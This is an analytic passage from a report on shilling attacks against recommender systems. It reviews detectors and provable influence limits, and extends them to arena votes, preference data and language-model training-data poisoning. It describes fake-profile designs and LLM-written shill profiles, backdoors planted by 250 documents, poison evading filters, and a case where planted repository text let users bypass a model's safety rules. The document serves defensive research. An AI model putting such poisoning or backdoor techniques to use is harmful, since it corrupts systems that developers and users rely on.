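Online shops and film sites have dealt with organised fake ratings for more than 20 years. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, give the example of Sony Pictures, which admitted in 2001 that it had advertised films with praise from critics who didn't exist. According to Van Roy and Yan, someone manipulated Amazon's recommendations in 2002 so that people who viewed a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide also saw a sex manual for gay men. When an attacker adds fake rater profiles to push an item up or down, researchers call it a shilling attack. Their methods for detecting shilling attacks are an obvious starting point for protecting arena votes and preference data.

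### How a site predicts what a user will like

Many sites use collaborative filtering, which uses other users' ratings to predict what a user will like. Suppose Alice hasn't seen film T. The table shows her ratings of four other films, the ratings of three real users, and one fake profile. The last two rows describe the whole site before the attack.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film T | Similarity to Alice |
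|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | – |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Cora | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Dan | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | −0.90 |
| Fake | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Average rating | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | |
| Number of ratings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | |

Similarity here is the correlation between two people's ratings of the films they have both rated, which is negative if their tastes are opposed. The site ignores people with negative similarity and averages the ratings of the rest, giving more weight to those most like Alice:

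predicted rating = Σ (similarity × rating) ÷ Σ similarity

If Ben and Cora are the only similar users who have rated film T, the prediction for Alice is (0.95 × 2 + 0.89 × 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.89), or about 1.5. One fake profile raises it to 2.7, and three identical ones raise it to 3.6. Real systems use more neighbours and adjust for people who rate everything generously, but fake profiles can distort their predictions in the same way.

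### How attackers build a profile

A fake profile gives the target item the highest rating to promote it, or the lowest to demote it. It also needs filler ratings of other items, because the site could not otherwise match the profile to similar users. Some attackers add high ratings for very popular items, which give the profile something in common with many users.

| Attack | Filler ratings | Popular items | What the attacker must know |
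|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Scattered around the site's overall average | None | The overall average |
| Average | Scattered around each item's own average | None | The average for every filler item |
| Bandwagon | As in the random attack | A few, with the highest rating | Which items are popular |

The fake in Alice's table comes from an average attack, with the random scatter left out. Many sites publish the averages that such an attack requires. Hiding them would not help much, because bandwagon attacks, which use bestsellers that anyone can look up, work nearly as well on this type of system. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about a site's ratings.

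### The damage from 100 fake users

Michael O'Mahony and colleagues had started this line of research a few years earlier by showing that fake users could move predicted ratings up or down. Lam and Riedl then measured the effect on what people see. They targeted 22 films at once, using about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film site that their research group runs.

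Adding 100 average-attack profiles, equal to 1.3% of the real users, raised the predicted ratings of the target films by 1.3 points on a five-point scale. Random profiles raised them by 0.8 points. The average attack also increased the mean number of target films in a user's top 40 recommendations from 0.57 to about 11. Using the same number of profiles to demote the films lowered their predicted ratings by almost a point and made them appear in the top 40 about 75% less often.

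The site's overall accuracy hardly changed. In the 24 versions of the experiment, the average error never rose by more than 0.023 points, so an operator who watched only that figure would have missed every attack. The overall accuracy of the poisoned reward models described earlier also hardly changed.

A second type of collaborative filtering, which compares items instead of users, was harder to manipulate. It predicts Alice's rating of film T from her ratings of similar films. Fake users can change which films are counted as similar, but not Alice's own ratings. The 100 average profiles raised its predictions by only 0.47 points. Researchers later devised the segment attack, which gives top ratings to the target and to other items of the same kind, and showed that it worked against this type of system.

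These experiments measured the damage fake users could do, without disguising them. Each fake user rated all 3,404 films, which no real person does, so a site could have found them by counting each user's ratings. Fake users who rated fewer films would be harder to spot, but they would also have less influence, because MovieLens's method gave little weight to similarity between users who had rated only a few of the same films.

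### Measuring how far a rater departs from the rest

In 2005, Paul-Alexandru Chirita and colleagues proposed several measures for finding fake profiles. One of them looks for people whose ratings differ from the average, and counts a difference for more if few people have rated the item:

deviation score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ ( |rating − item's average| ÷ number of ratings the item has )

N is the number of items the person has rated, and the sum runs over all of them. The weighting makes sense because attackers often target obscure items, whose averages are easiest to move.

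With the fake profile added, film T has ten ratings and an average of 2.3. The fake's rating of 5 is 2.7 above that average, so it contributes 2.7 ÷ 10, or 0.27. Its other ratings copy the averages and contribute nothing, so its score is 0.27 ÷ 5, or 0.054. The table shows everyone's score, multiplied by 1,000 to make it easier to read, before and after the attacker adds nine copies of the fake.

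| Rater | With one fake | With nine fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 6.4 | 17.1 |
| Cora | 26.4 | 28.2 |
| Dan | 55.6 | 18.3 |
| Each fake | 54.0 | 16.7 |

The single fake stands out from Ben and Cora, but Dan, who has unusual tastes and sincerely loves the film, has an even higher score. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, considered this problem unavoidable. Collaborative filtering is valuable partly because it serves people with unusual tastes, and nobody can be certain whether a strange profile belongs to one of these people or to an attacker.

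With nine fakes, the measure fails in a different way. The fakes have pulled the film's average up to 3.5, and they now look less suspicious than any honest person who rated it. Cora, who disliked the film, looks the most suspicious. A measure based on agreement with the majority works only while honest raters are the majority, and an obscure item may have very few of them.

Nine top ratings for an obscure film would look odd if they arrived in the same week. Williams argued that a detector trained to recognise the best-known attacks, which do the most damage per profile, forces attackers to use weaker designs that need more profiles. A site can then notice the surge in ratings by tracking them over time. This argument assumes that profiles that look different are also less effective.

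### Finding raters who resemble one another

Attackers usually create all their fake profiles the same way, so a site can also look for groups of users with suspiciously similar ratings. The simplest method counts how many other users each user closely resembles. *Advancing Recommender Systems by Mitigating Shilling Attacks* (Chichani, Golwala and colleagues, 2018) flagged any user whose ratings had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of more than a certain number of others.

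In the example with nine fakes, each fake has a correlation of 1 with the other eight, while no real user has a correlation as high as 0.95 with anyone. The method therefore finds all nine fakes, which the deviation score could not do. However, it nearly counts an honest pair, Alice and Ben, whose correlation is 0.949.

Chichani and colleagues set the limit on lookalikes at 10% of the number of real users, and suggested that any smaller group of fakes would not affect the recommendations. Lam and Riedl's results contradict that, because 25 average profiles, equal to 0.3% of the number of real users, raised predictions on MovieLens by one point. A lower limit would catch such a group, but also more honest people with common tastes.

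Mehta and Nejdl used principal component analysis, which finds the few main patterns that account for most of the variation in a large table. On a film site, one pattern might separate people who like action films from people who like romances. Each user has a weight for each pattern, which measures how much that user contributes to it. Fake profiles made from averages and random numbers vary together but contribute little to the main patterns of real taste. Mehta and Nejdl therefore added up the squares of each user's weights for the main patterns and flagged the users with the smallest totals.

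This approach needs no examples of past attacks, which was its main attraction. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, pointed out that earlier detectors needed a lot of training data and that many of the users they flagged were honest. Mehta reported high accuracy for the new methods.

That accuracy depended on attackers still building profiles the old way. They can evade detection by choosing filler items only from the most popular ones, a design known as "average over popular". Honest users also rate mostly popular items, so the fakes blend in better. The deviation score is also less useful, because each popular item has so many ratings that a difference from its average adds almost nothing to the score.

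### Detection rates in later tests

Later researchers ran the older detectors against newer attacks, some of which use neural networks to design the fake profiles. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested six detectors under the same conditions, because earlier studies had used different data and settings. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several more alongside its own detector. The table shows a selection of the results. Ranges for *RecAD* are across five attacks, and ranges for *SemanticShield* are across the averages for three datasets.

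| Detector | Tested by | Fakes caught | Honest users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Wang and colleagues | 0–6% | 1–2% |
| BayesDetector, trained on labelled fakes | Wang and colleagues | 90–91% | 5–6% |
| Principal components | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 21–34% | 17–44% |
| Llama 3 70B, reading item descriptions | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 86–93% | 0.7–2.3% |
| SemanticShield | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 99–100% | 0.1–0.5% |

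The principal-component method did badly on average in both tests. It caught every fake in one combination of attack and dataset, but none in many others. Researchers testing a new detector have little incentive to get the best out of an old one, but Wang and colleagues, who had no detector of their own to promote, found the same weakness.

Because fakes are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that many of the flagged users are honest. Suppose a site has 10,000 honest users and 100 fakes. At the rates for clothing shoppers, the principal-component method would catch 26 fakes and flag about 3,200 honest users. SemanticShield would catch nearly all the fakes and flag 51 honest users, so about a third of the users it flagged would be honest.

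Attacks have become unreliable too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the old random attack never made its target more visible. One neural attack raised the share of Amazon game buyers who saw its targets in their top 50 recommendations from 0.03% to 44%, but it had access to 20% of the site's data. It had much less effect on MovieLens and Yelp.

### Profiles written by language models

An attacker with a language model can create convincing fake profiles without the site's data. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini invent people who might like the target product. The model then chose other products to match each person's interests, and rated and reviewed them. These reviews mentioned qualities that the other products shared with the target, so that a recommender system that uses review text would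 connect them.

The researchers tested the attack on Amazon data, adding fake users equal to 5% of the number of real ones. On one recommender system that used only ratings, the attack put the target book in 19% of users' top tens, compared with 10% for a random attack and 7% for an average attack. A segment attack did equally well on books and better on pet supplies. On systems that also read reviews, the new attack beat the older ones in nearly every test, but never put its target in more than 3% of top tens.

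Gu and colleagues also ran two detectors on the profiles, and both performed worst on the ones written by the language model. This undermines the argument that attackers must choose between effective profiles and inconspicuous ones. However, both detectors used only ratings, and the researchers didn't test whether the reviews would reveal the fakes.

SemanticShield examines the content of the rated items as well as users' behaviour. It first selects suspects using two behavioural tests that need little computation, which check for resemblance to another user and a large share of unpopular items. A small language model then uses the titles and descriptions of everything each suspect has rated to assess whether one real person would plausibly have chosen them. A profile with random filler tends to fail because its choices don't make sense together. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained the model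 on fakes from six types of attack, and it also detected 97–100% of the fakes from two types not used in training.

Nobody seems to have tested SemanticShield on profiles written by a language model. That would be a much harder test, because such profiles are meant to be coherent, and SemanticShield checks for coherence. Many might also pass its first two tests, because Gu and colleagues selected their invented people for variety and the simulated site showed them mostly popular products. SemanticShield accepts any profile that passes those two tests without having its own language model examine it.

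In the results so far, attackers do better against detectors that see only ratings, while defenders do better against fake profiles with random filler. When both sides use their newest methods and a site judges each profile separately, attackers probably have the advantage, because they can keep rewriting a profile until a detector similar to the site's accepts it. A site has a better chance if it looks for things that are hard to fake in large numbers, such as accounts with a long history.

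### Voters and annotators

To apply these methods to AI, one can treat voters and annotators as the raters, and models or answers as the items.

| Recommender system | Arena ranking | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Voter | Annotator |
| Item | Model | Answer |
| Target | Model that the attacker wants to promote | Answers with the content that the attacker wants |
| Filler ratings | Honest votes in other battles | Ordinary comparisons |

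The deviation score has a direct equivalent in an arena. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts how often each model should win, so the platform can check whether someone's votes are unusually surprising. But a single dishonest vote between good models is hardly surprising. If the top model wins only 58% of its votes against the 20th, an honest voter who judges that pair ten times has a 0.4% chance (0.58^10) of preferring the top model every time. Among a million such voters, over 4,000 would look as biased as a shill. An attacker can also mix in some honest votes, which was enough to evade most of the tests that Min and colleagues tried.

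Similarity between voters is even harder to measure. With 129 models, there are 8,256 pairs. If two people each cast 20 votes on random pairs, they will have only 0.05 pairs in common on average, and they will probably have asked different questions even on a shared pair. The platform could compare how they treated each model instead of each pair, but it would usually have only one vote per model. It would do better to pool thousands of votes and look for unusual groups, using account and timing data in addition to the logins and bot checks that arena platforms already have.

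Paid annotators are much easier to check, because their employer knows who they are and can give several people the same comparisons. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, 212 reversed comparisons corrupted a reward model. If one annotator had made them all and a colleague had independently repeated a random 5% of that annotator's work, the colleague would have seen about 11 of the 212. The annotator's preference for the harmful answer in all of those would be hard to explain as a difference in taste. The check would be less useful if the annotator were promoting a product, since both answers may be acceptable, or if the colleague were part of the plot.

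Other preference data contain much less evidence of coordination. Chatbot users who click a thumbs-up button are judging their own conversations, so no two of them rate the same answer. If a model made the judgments, there are no separate raters to compare. The target is also harder to see than on a shopping site, where fake ratings for a film all appear on that film's page. A campaign to promote a soft drink might be spread over thousands of different answers, and a developer would have to group the answers by subject, and happen to include soft drinks, to notice it.

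### Honest groups that look like colluders

Coordinated ratings aren't always fake. In 2008, fans of the video game Spore gathered on its Amazon page to complain about its copy-protection software. Their ratings distorted the game's recommendations, but they were real customers with a genuine grievance. Researchers who study shilling don't count such protests as attacks, though probably no automatic method could tell the two apart.

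Arena rankings are especially prone to this confusion because voters have different needs. Hungarian speakers may all prefer a model that writes good Hungarian, even if most other voters rank it low. They would have high deviation scores and resemble one another, as shills do. Discarding their votes would make the ranking less accurate for them. But Fleisig and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit the same difference by adding many honest votes in Hungarian. The platform could not distinguish this attack from ordinary voting by Hungarian speakers using the votes alone.

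On a large platform, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag many honest visitors. At a rate of 0.5%, it would flag 50,000 of every ten million, and if most of those flagged belonged to a few language groups, those groups could lose much of their influence. The platform could reduce this harm by giving suspicious votes less weight instead of discarding them, but the attacker would then keep some influence too.

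Stricter entry requirements have a similar drawback. Williams warned that asking users to register and solve puzzles drives many of them away, and a site with fewer honest raters is easier to manipulate.

### Why the methods don't transfer to web text

Every rating on a shopping site belongs to an account, but much web text has no identifiable author, and many sites accept comments from people who haven't registered. A developer could treat each domain as a rater, but domains are cheap, and the Pravda network keeps adding new ones. Similar text on different domains isn't good evidence of collusion, since hundreds of newspapers print the same news-agency stories.

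Web pages also have nothing like a common set of items that everyone rates. A developer could extract factual claims from each page and check which sites agree, but most pages would have few claims in common. On an obscure subject, the planted pages might be the only ones, as in the data voids described earlier. Film T had the same problem once there were as many fakes as honest raters.

One person may be able to poison a corpus. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so it is not independent. If the account is right, a detector that searched for coordinated authors would have missed the attack, because only one person carried it out.

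A developer who can't tell whether the people who wrote its data are trustworthy has to check the text itself. Banerjee and Aarne recommend filtering for poisoned content and keeping records of where all the data came from, but consider both methods underdeveloped. They note that checking samples by hand becomes less useful as datasets grow. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If those documents were of average length, someone who read 10,000 random documents would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read nearly 1.9 million, and they would also have to recognise the poison.

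Automatic filters can check everything, but only for the faults they were designed to find, and in the BenchDoor experiments poison easily passed filters designed for other faults. More generally, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026) found that defences applied only to the training data are not enough to stop poisoning. Filters and rater checks can still make an attack harder, but a developer can't assume that they have removed all the poison, so some researchers look for guarantees that hold even if nobody detects the attacker.

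## Proven limits on what manipulators can do

A site that can't tell fake raters from honest ones can still limit the harm any rater can do. A statistical detector may miss a new kind of fake, but a limit on harm can hold for every kind. If the limit is low enough, an attack isn't worth the trouble. The hard part is keeping the ratings useful. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) points out that a site could be perfectly secure if it discarded every rating. Researchers therefore also try to prove how much honest information a defence discards.

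### A limit on average distortion

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved a limit for a class of methods they call linear. If a share r of the profiles is fake, a linear method's initial forecast of a new user's ratings is a blend:

forecast = (1 − r) × forecast from honest profiles alone + r × forecast from fake profiles alone

The site's operators don't know which profiles are fake. But each time the user rates something, the method gives more weight to the profiles that predicted the rating well. A fake profile does no harm while it predicts well, and it loses its influence if it predicts badly.

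The blend always gives a sequence of ratings at least (1 − r) times the probability that the honest forecast gives it. With 10% fakes, for example, the probability can't fall below 90% of its honest value. Because this holds for the whole sequence, however long it is, the average effect per rating shrinks as the user rates more products. If n is the number of products rated:

average distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

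Distortion here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a site that predicts only whether a user will like something, Yan and Van Roy turned this into a limit on lost accuracy:

average drop in accuracy ≤ √( (1/2n) × ln(1/(1 − r)) )

Suppose a site is right 80% of the time without manipulation, and 10% of its data is fake. For a user who has rated 21 products, the formula gives √(0.105/42), or about 0.05, so manipulation can lower accuracy to about 75% at worst. This limit holds even if the attackers work together and know every honest rating, but it assumes that the user's tastes follow the patterns in the honest data.

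The required number of ratings rises slowly as fakes take over the site:

| Share of data that is fake | Ratings needed to keep the average drop to about 5 points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21 |
| 50% | 139 |
| 90% | 461 |
| 99% | 921 |

Nearest-neighbour methods, like the one that predicted Alice's rating in the previous section, have no such guarantee. Yan and Van Roy showed this with an example in which half the profiles are fake. All the honest users like odd-numbered products and dislike even-numbered ones, but each has rated only some of them. The attacker copies every honest profile and fills in its gaps with the wrong ratings.

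To predict whether a new user will like the next odd-numbered product, the site finds the most similar profiles that have rated it. A third of these are honest, a third are fakes that copied the right rating, and a third are fakes that filled in a missing rating with the wrong one. The prediction is therefore off by a third. More ratings from the user don't help, because every honest profile has a fake copy that is just as similar to the user.

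Yan and Van Roy also tested three methods on ratings of 500 films by 4,000 Netflix users, adding fake profiles that promoted half the films. A linear method and an approximately linear one stayed below the theoretical limit even when half the profiles were fake, while a nearest-neighbour method went far above it. The first two methods were also more accurate for users who had rated many films, though none of the three matched Netflix's own system. For approximately linear methods, the proof covers only large datasets and assumes that the fake profiles follow a fixed pattern, so it doesn't rule out a cleverer attack.

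### What the average can hide

Yan and Van Roy warn that their limit doesn't protect any particular product. A fake profile can rate everything honestly except its target, so the recommender can't use a user's history to discount the profile. If 10% of profiles are fakes of this kind, a target film that a user has a 20% chance of liking gets a predicted chance of 28% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 100%).

Eight points may be enough to change what the site recommends, because many films have similar predicted ratings. Yan and Van Roy suspect this is why Netflix offered $1 million for reducing its typical error from 0.238 to 0.214 on a scale from 0 to 1.

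An attacker could do more damage by concentrating on one group of users. Suppose a tenth of the honest users share an unusual taste, and all the fake profiles imitate it. Those honest users make up 9% of all profiles and the fakes 10%, so more than half of the profiles with that taste are fake. The prediction for the target film rises from 20% to 62% for this group. The limit still holds because it averages over all users, most of whom are unaffected.

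### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami limit the harm that each rater can do. Their method, the influence limiter, uses the order in which ratings arrive:

1. Each new rater starts with a small allowance, c/n. The site chooses n, the number of fake identities it wants to withstand, and c, the total damage it will tolerate from them.
2. When someone rates an item, the site records how far the rating moved its prediction for a particular user.
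3. When that user later rates the item, the site checks whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. It adds any improvement to the rater's allowance and subtracts any damage.
4. The site scales down the rater's effect on the next item so that, even if the rating is completely wrong, the damage can't exceed the allowance.

Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with up to n fake identities can't cause more than c of immediate damage, added up over all items. Their system meets this standard because each identity can do at most c/n more damage than good. The guarantee doesn't depend on what share of the raters is honest. Raters who want as much influence as possible also do best by rating honestly.

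This protection also limits honest newcomers, whose ratings barely count at first. Suppose c is 1 and n is 1,000, so each rater starts with an allowance of 0.001. A rating at full strength can do at most one unit of damage, so the site first uses a newcomer's ratings at a thousandth of their strength. If an honest newcomer's ratings would improve each prediction by 0.2 units at full strength, the allowance grows by 20% with each item, and the ratings reach full strength after 38 items. By then, the site has missed about 6.6 units of improvement.

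To withstand a million fakes instead of 1,000, the site would make the same rater wait for 76 items and would miss about 14.2 units. A thousandfold increase in fakes roughly doubles the loss, because the allowance grows exponentially. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(n/c).

They also proved that no other design can do fundamentally better. In the worst case, any (n, c)-robust system must discard information of the order of log(n/c) from each honest rater, because some fakes will look accurate by luck. If 1,000 accounts guess at random whether a user will like each item, about one will be right ten times in a row. Among a million, about one will be right 20 times in a row. A site that might face more fakes therefore needs a longer record from each account before it can trust it.

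No recommender system can be both useful and robust against an attacker who can create unlimited fake identities (sybils). Requiring raters to build a longer track record would not stop the attacker, so a robust system would have to ignore all its honest raters.

Any practical version of the influence limiter therefore needs to make identities scarce. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) similarly concludes that, in open networks, limits on how fast accounts can act work only if identities have a cost. In its simulations, the strictest scoring rule made large groups of sybils lose rank, but it also made honest accounts' ranks reflect their quality less accurately.

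Faking feedback costs almost nothing in some current systems. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for registering AI agents on blockchains and recording feedback about them. Faking an agent's reputation took one feedback record, which cost between $0.0027 and $0.055 across three blockchains. At the lowest price, a million fake records would cost $2,700. The study recommends limiting the influence of each person or organisation instead of each account. But attackers can also hire real people, and by 2007 there was a market in votes on the news site Digg.

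Another weakness of the influence limiter is that it counts only the immediate change in a prediction. An attacker may therefore be able to post a rating that does little immediate harm but causes the system to misinterpret later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a greater danger for recommender systems than for prediction markets, because attackers often know the formula and can work out the effect in advance.

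The limiter also lets someone who has given hundreds of helpful ratings use the allowance they have built up on one very harmful rating. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, where one bad film doesn't outweigh many good ones, but a data supplier could likewise follow many good deliveries with a poisoned one.

### A guarantee for every honest group

A single forecast for everyone can fail a minority with unusual needs. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a protocol whose guarantee covers every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes.

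His model has N users and T rounds. In each round, two users get a chance to deal with each other, and either can refuse. A deal brings each of them a payoff between −ρ and ρ. A film or restaurant can also count as a user, one that always accepts and gains nothing.

Christiano compares a group's total payoff with what it would have earned if its members had known one another from the start, always accepted deals among themselves and refused everyone else. For every group that follows the protocol, the expected result is:

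group's payoff ≥ ideal payoff − O(ρ × ∛(N × T²))

The O means "at most some constant times". The subtracted term, called regret, is the loss from not knowing in advance whom to trust. Per round, it is proportional to ρ × ∛(N/T), so it becomes small once there are many more rounds than users.

The protocol keeps a table of probabilities, one for each pair of users, that determine how often the two should deal with each other. All the probabilities start at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm raises some and lowers others to increase payoffs. Over time, its adjustments do nearly as well as the best fixed adjustment chosen in hindsight.

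The algorithm does nearly as well as every fixed adjustment, including the one that brings an honest group's members together and separates them from outsiders. If the group were earning much less than its ideal, that adjustment would have helped a lot, so the group can't be far below its ideal. The same argument applies to every honest group, and the protocol doesn't need to know which groups exist.

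Honest users can therefore be a minority. The protocol doesn't use a vote to decide who is honest, and a dishonest majority can't stop members of an honest group from benefiting when they deal with one another. If each user has k rounds on average, each dishonest user adds regret of the order of ρ × k^(2/3) at most. A small honest group spreads that regret over fewer people, so it needs more rounds before the guarantee is useful.

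Christiano also proved that in the worst case every protocol has a regret of at least the order of ρ × √(N × T). His proof makes all the payoffs random, so no protocol can predict them, but in hindsight there is always a group whose members happened to do well together. He thinks a better protocol could probably reach this lower limit.

The influence limiter works only if the same raters advise a user on many items that the user later judges. Christiano's protocol can use long chains of indirect experience between people who have never met, but it gives a weaker limit on the damage per fake identity. He acknowledges that it wouldn't discourage an attacker who can cheaply create many fake identities. One remedy he suggests is to charge each new user a deposit and refund it if the user's dealings go well.

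He calls the protocol far from practical. It handles one deal at a time, and it relies on honest users to report their payoffs truthfully, even though they can sometimes gain by lying. In one example, he estimates that better bounds could reduce the interactions needed per user from tens of thousands to hundreds.

### Data suppliers as raters

None of these three papers is about AI developers, so applying them to training data is an extrapolation. A developer could treat each data supplier as a rater. It would train one small model with a supplier's latest batch and another without it, compare the two models on private tests, and adjust the supplier's allowance by the difference. New suppliers would start with a tiny share of the training data.

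This would probably work best with annotation firms, because a developer buys from them repeatedly, and worst with websites, where new identities are easy to create. In an arena, a visitor who votes only a few times would never gain much influence, since the rater in the example above needed 38 accurate ratings to reach full influence. The platform would also need some way to decide which votes were accurate.

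Christiano's protocol would suit a group of developers who shared their experience of public datasets. A developer that needs good Hungarian and one that needs good code could each end up with suitable data. But if ten developers were choosing among 1,000 datasets, and the unknown constants are 1, the current protocol would take about a million trials to reduce the regret to a tenth of ρ per trial. Even a protocol that reached the lower limit would take about 100,000. The developers are also competitors, so some might lie about which data had helped them.

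Yan and Van Roy's limit doesn't apply to a language model trained on pooled data, because training a neural network on two datasets together isn't the same as averaging the models trained on each. A developer could get closer to their setting by training a separate model on each source and blending the models' predictions. If a backdoored source had 10% of the weight and the trigger appeared, the blend would give the attacker's response about 10% of the time. However, each model would probably be worse because it would learn from only part of the data.

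Limits on influence also work poorly when a tiny influence can do great harm. In pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which would be 0.00004% of a one-trillion-token corpus. A new supplier's starting allowance would have to be smaller than that to rule out such an attack, and colluding suppliers could still combine their allowances.

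### Feedback that exposes bad data

All three results depend on later feedback. Yan and Van Roy's methods learn from the user's own ratings, the influence limiter relies on a user later judging the item, and Christiano's protocol uses the payoff from each deal. A dormant backdoor produces no feedback of this kind until someone uses the trigger.

Testing with inputs that resemble the trigger may not expose a poisoned model. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, poisoned models still behaved normally on such inputs.

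Feedback can even increase an attacker's influence. In the BenchDoor experiments by Wu and colleagues, poisoned data raised benchmark scores. An influence limiter that relied on those scores would therefore increase the data supplier's allowance with each delivery, even if the benchmark were private.

Private evaluations are more useful against bad data that affects ordinary answers. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) studied a manager who wants to pick the best items from a large collection, using a few of their own ratings and many from a crowd that may be mostly dishonest. Reliable raters tend to agree, so they form a large cluster. For example, if at least a fifth of the raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters that large, and the manager can choose the one that best matches their own ratings.

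Without some trusted ratings, it is impossible to tell which raters are right whenever the reliable ones are a minority. The dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but shuffle the items, so that the two groups looked equally consistent.

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the number of ratings the manager must make doesn't grow with the number of raters or items. Suppose half the raters are reliable, half the items are good, and the manager accepts a loss in average quality of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the unknown constants set to 1, their formulas give about 150 ratings for the manager and 10,000 for each rater. If only a tenth of the raters are reliable, the manager needs about 230 ratings and each rater 1.25 million. The researchers think the number for each rater could probably be reduced.

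The proof assumes that reliable raters make independent errors. That may be a poor assumption if the raters are AI models, which often choose the same wrong answers.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extended the idea to other kinds of learning. When most of the data is bad, an algorithm may still be able to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate. A few verified examples can then identify a good one. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so it roughly doubles when the list grows from 1,000 candidates to a million. But the chosen answer is only as precise as the candidates, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) describes the best achievable accuracy as an open question.

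This suggests that a developer could choose among many models or data sources using a fairly small set of carefully checked private tests. But the tests can only distinguish candidates that answer some of the questions differently. A backdoored model may give the same answers as a clean one to every question that doesn't contain the trigger, in which case adding more questions without the trigger won't help.

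Private tests are more likely to reveal a backdoor if its trigger is common. If the trigger is a topic that comes up in one of every 1,000 requests, a random sample of 3,000 requests has a 95% chance of including it. The developer would still have to notice that the answer was wrong. Topics triggered some of the backdoors in Wu and colleagues' experiments, so broad testing might catch them. If the trigger is a secret string of characters, even millions of ordinary requests would probably not include it.

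A defender can also try to detect a backdoor at the moment someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a model so that its answer changes on that input and on very few others. The defender then gets either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

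A defender with unlimited computing power can usually tell whether an input is a trigger if the altered model differs from the original rarely enough. How rare the differences must be depends on how complex the models can be. The defender predicts the model's answer to the suspicious input from a small sample of its other answers, repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the model's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger.

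Defenders with realistic computing power have weaker guarantees. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect backdoors in every model in a very broad class, polynomial-size circuits. However, their attacker can alter the model in any way, whereas someone who poisons a dataset has to rely on the developer's training to create the backdoor. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an efficient way to catch backdoors planted through data.

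## Spreading reliance over several sources

No known method catches or limits every kind of poison, so developers might at least try to avoid all failing at once. Suppose ten developers train on one source that has a 5% chance of containing poison, and poison in a source ruins every model trained on it. Alternatively, suppose each developer trains on its own source, which has an independent 5% chance of containing poison.

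| | One shared source | Ten independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of models that fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 5% | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Chance that all ten fail | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |

If ten developers rely on one source with a 5% chance of failing, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail together. If each relies on a separate source with the same, independent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 40% (1 − 0.95^10), and the chance that all ten fail drops to 0.05^10. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with separate sources failures happen more often and usually affect only one or two developers.

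Real sources are seldom completely separate. A standard formula converts n related sources into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two sources' failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. Ten sources with a ρ of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number of independent sources can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here.

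The formula measures how much averaging over the sources reduces variation, not the chance that all of them fail. Suppose each of ten sources has a 5% chance of failing, and that 60% of the time a single event determines whether all ten fail, while otherwise they are independent. The correlation is then 0.6, and all ten fail about 3% of the time (0.6 × 5%). Treating them as 1.6 independent sources would give only 0.9%. The 0.6 is an illustration, since nobody has measured this correlation for poisoning, and the correlations between models' ordinary mistakes can't be used to estimate it.

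### When a shared source is safer

The better arrangement depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If each failed model does the same harm regardless of the others, the average harm is equal under both arrangements. If the harm grows with the square of the number of failures, perhaps because users have fewer sound models to switch to, the average is 5 units with the shared source (0.05 × 10²) and 0.7 with separate sources. If the first failure does all the harm and further failures add none, the average is 0.05 units with the shared source and 0.40 with separate ones.

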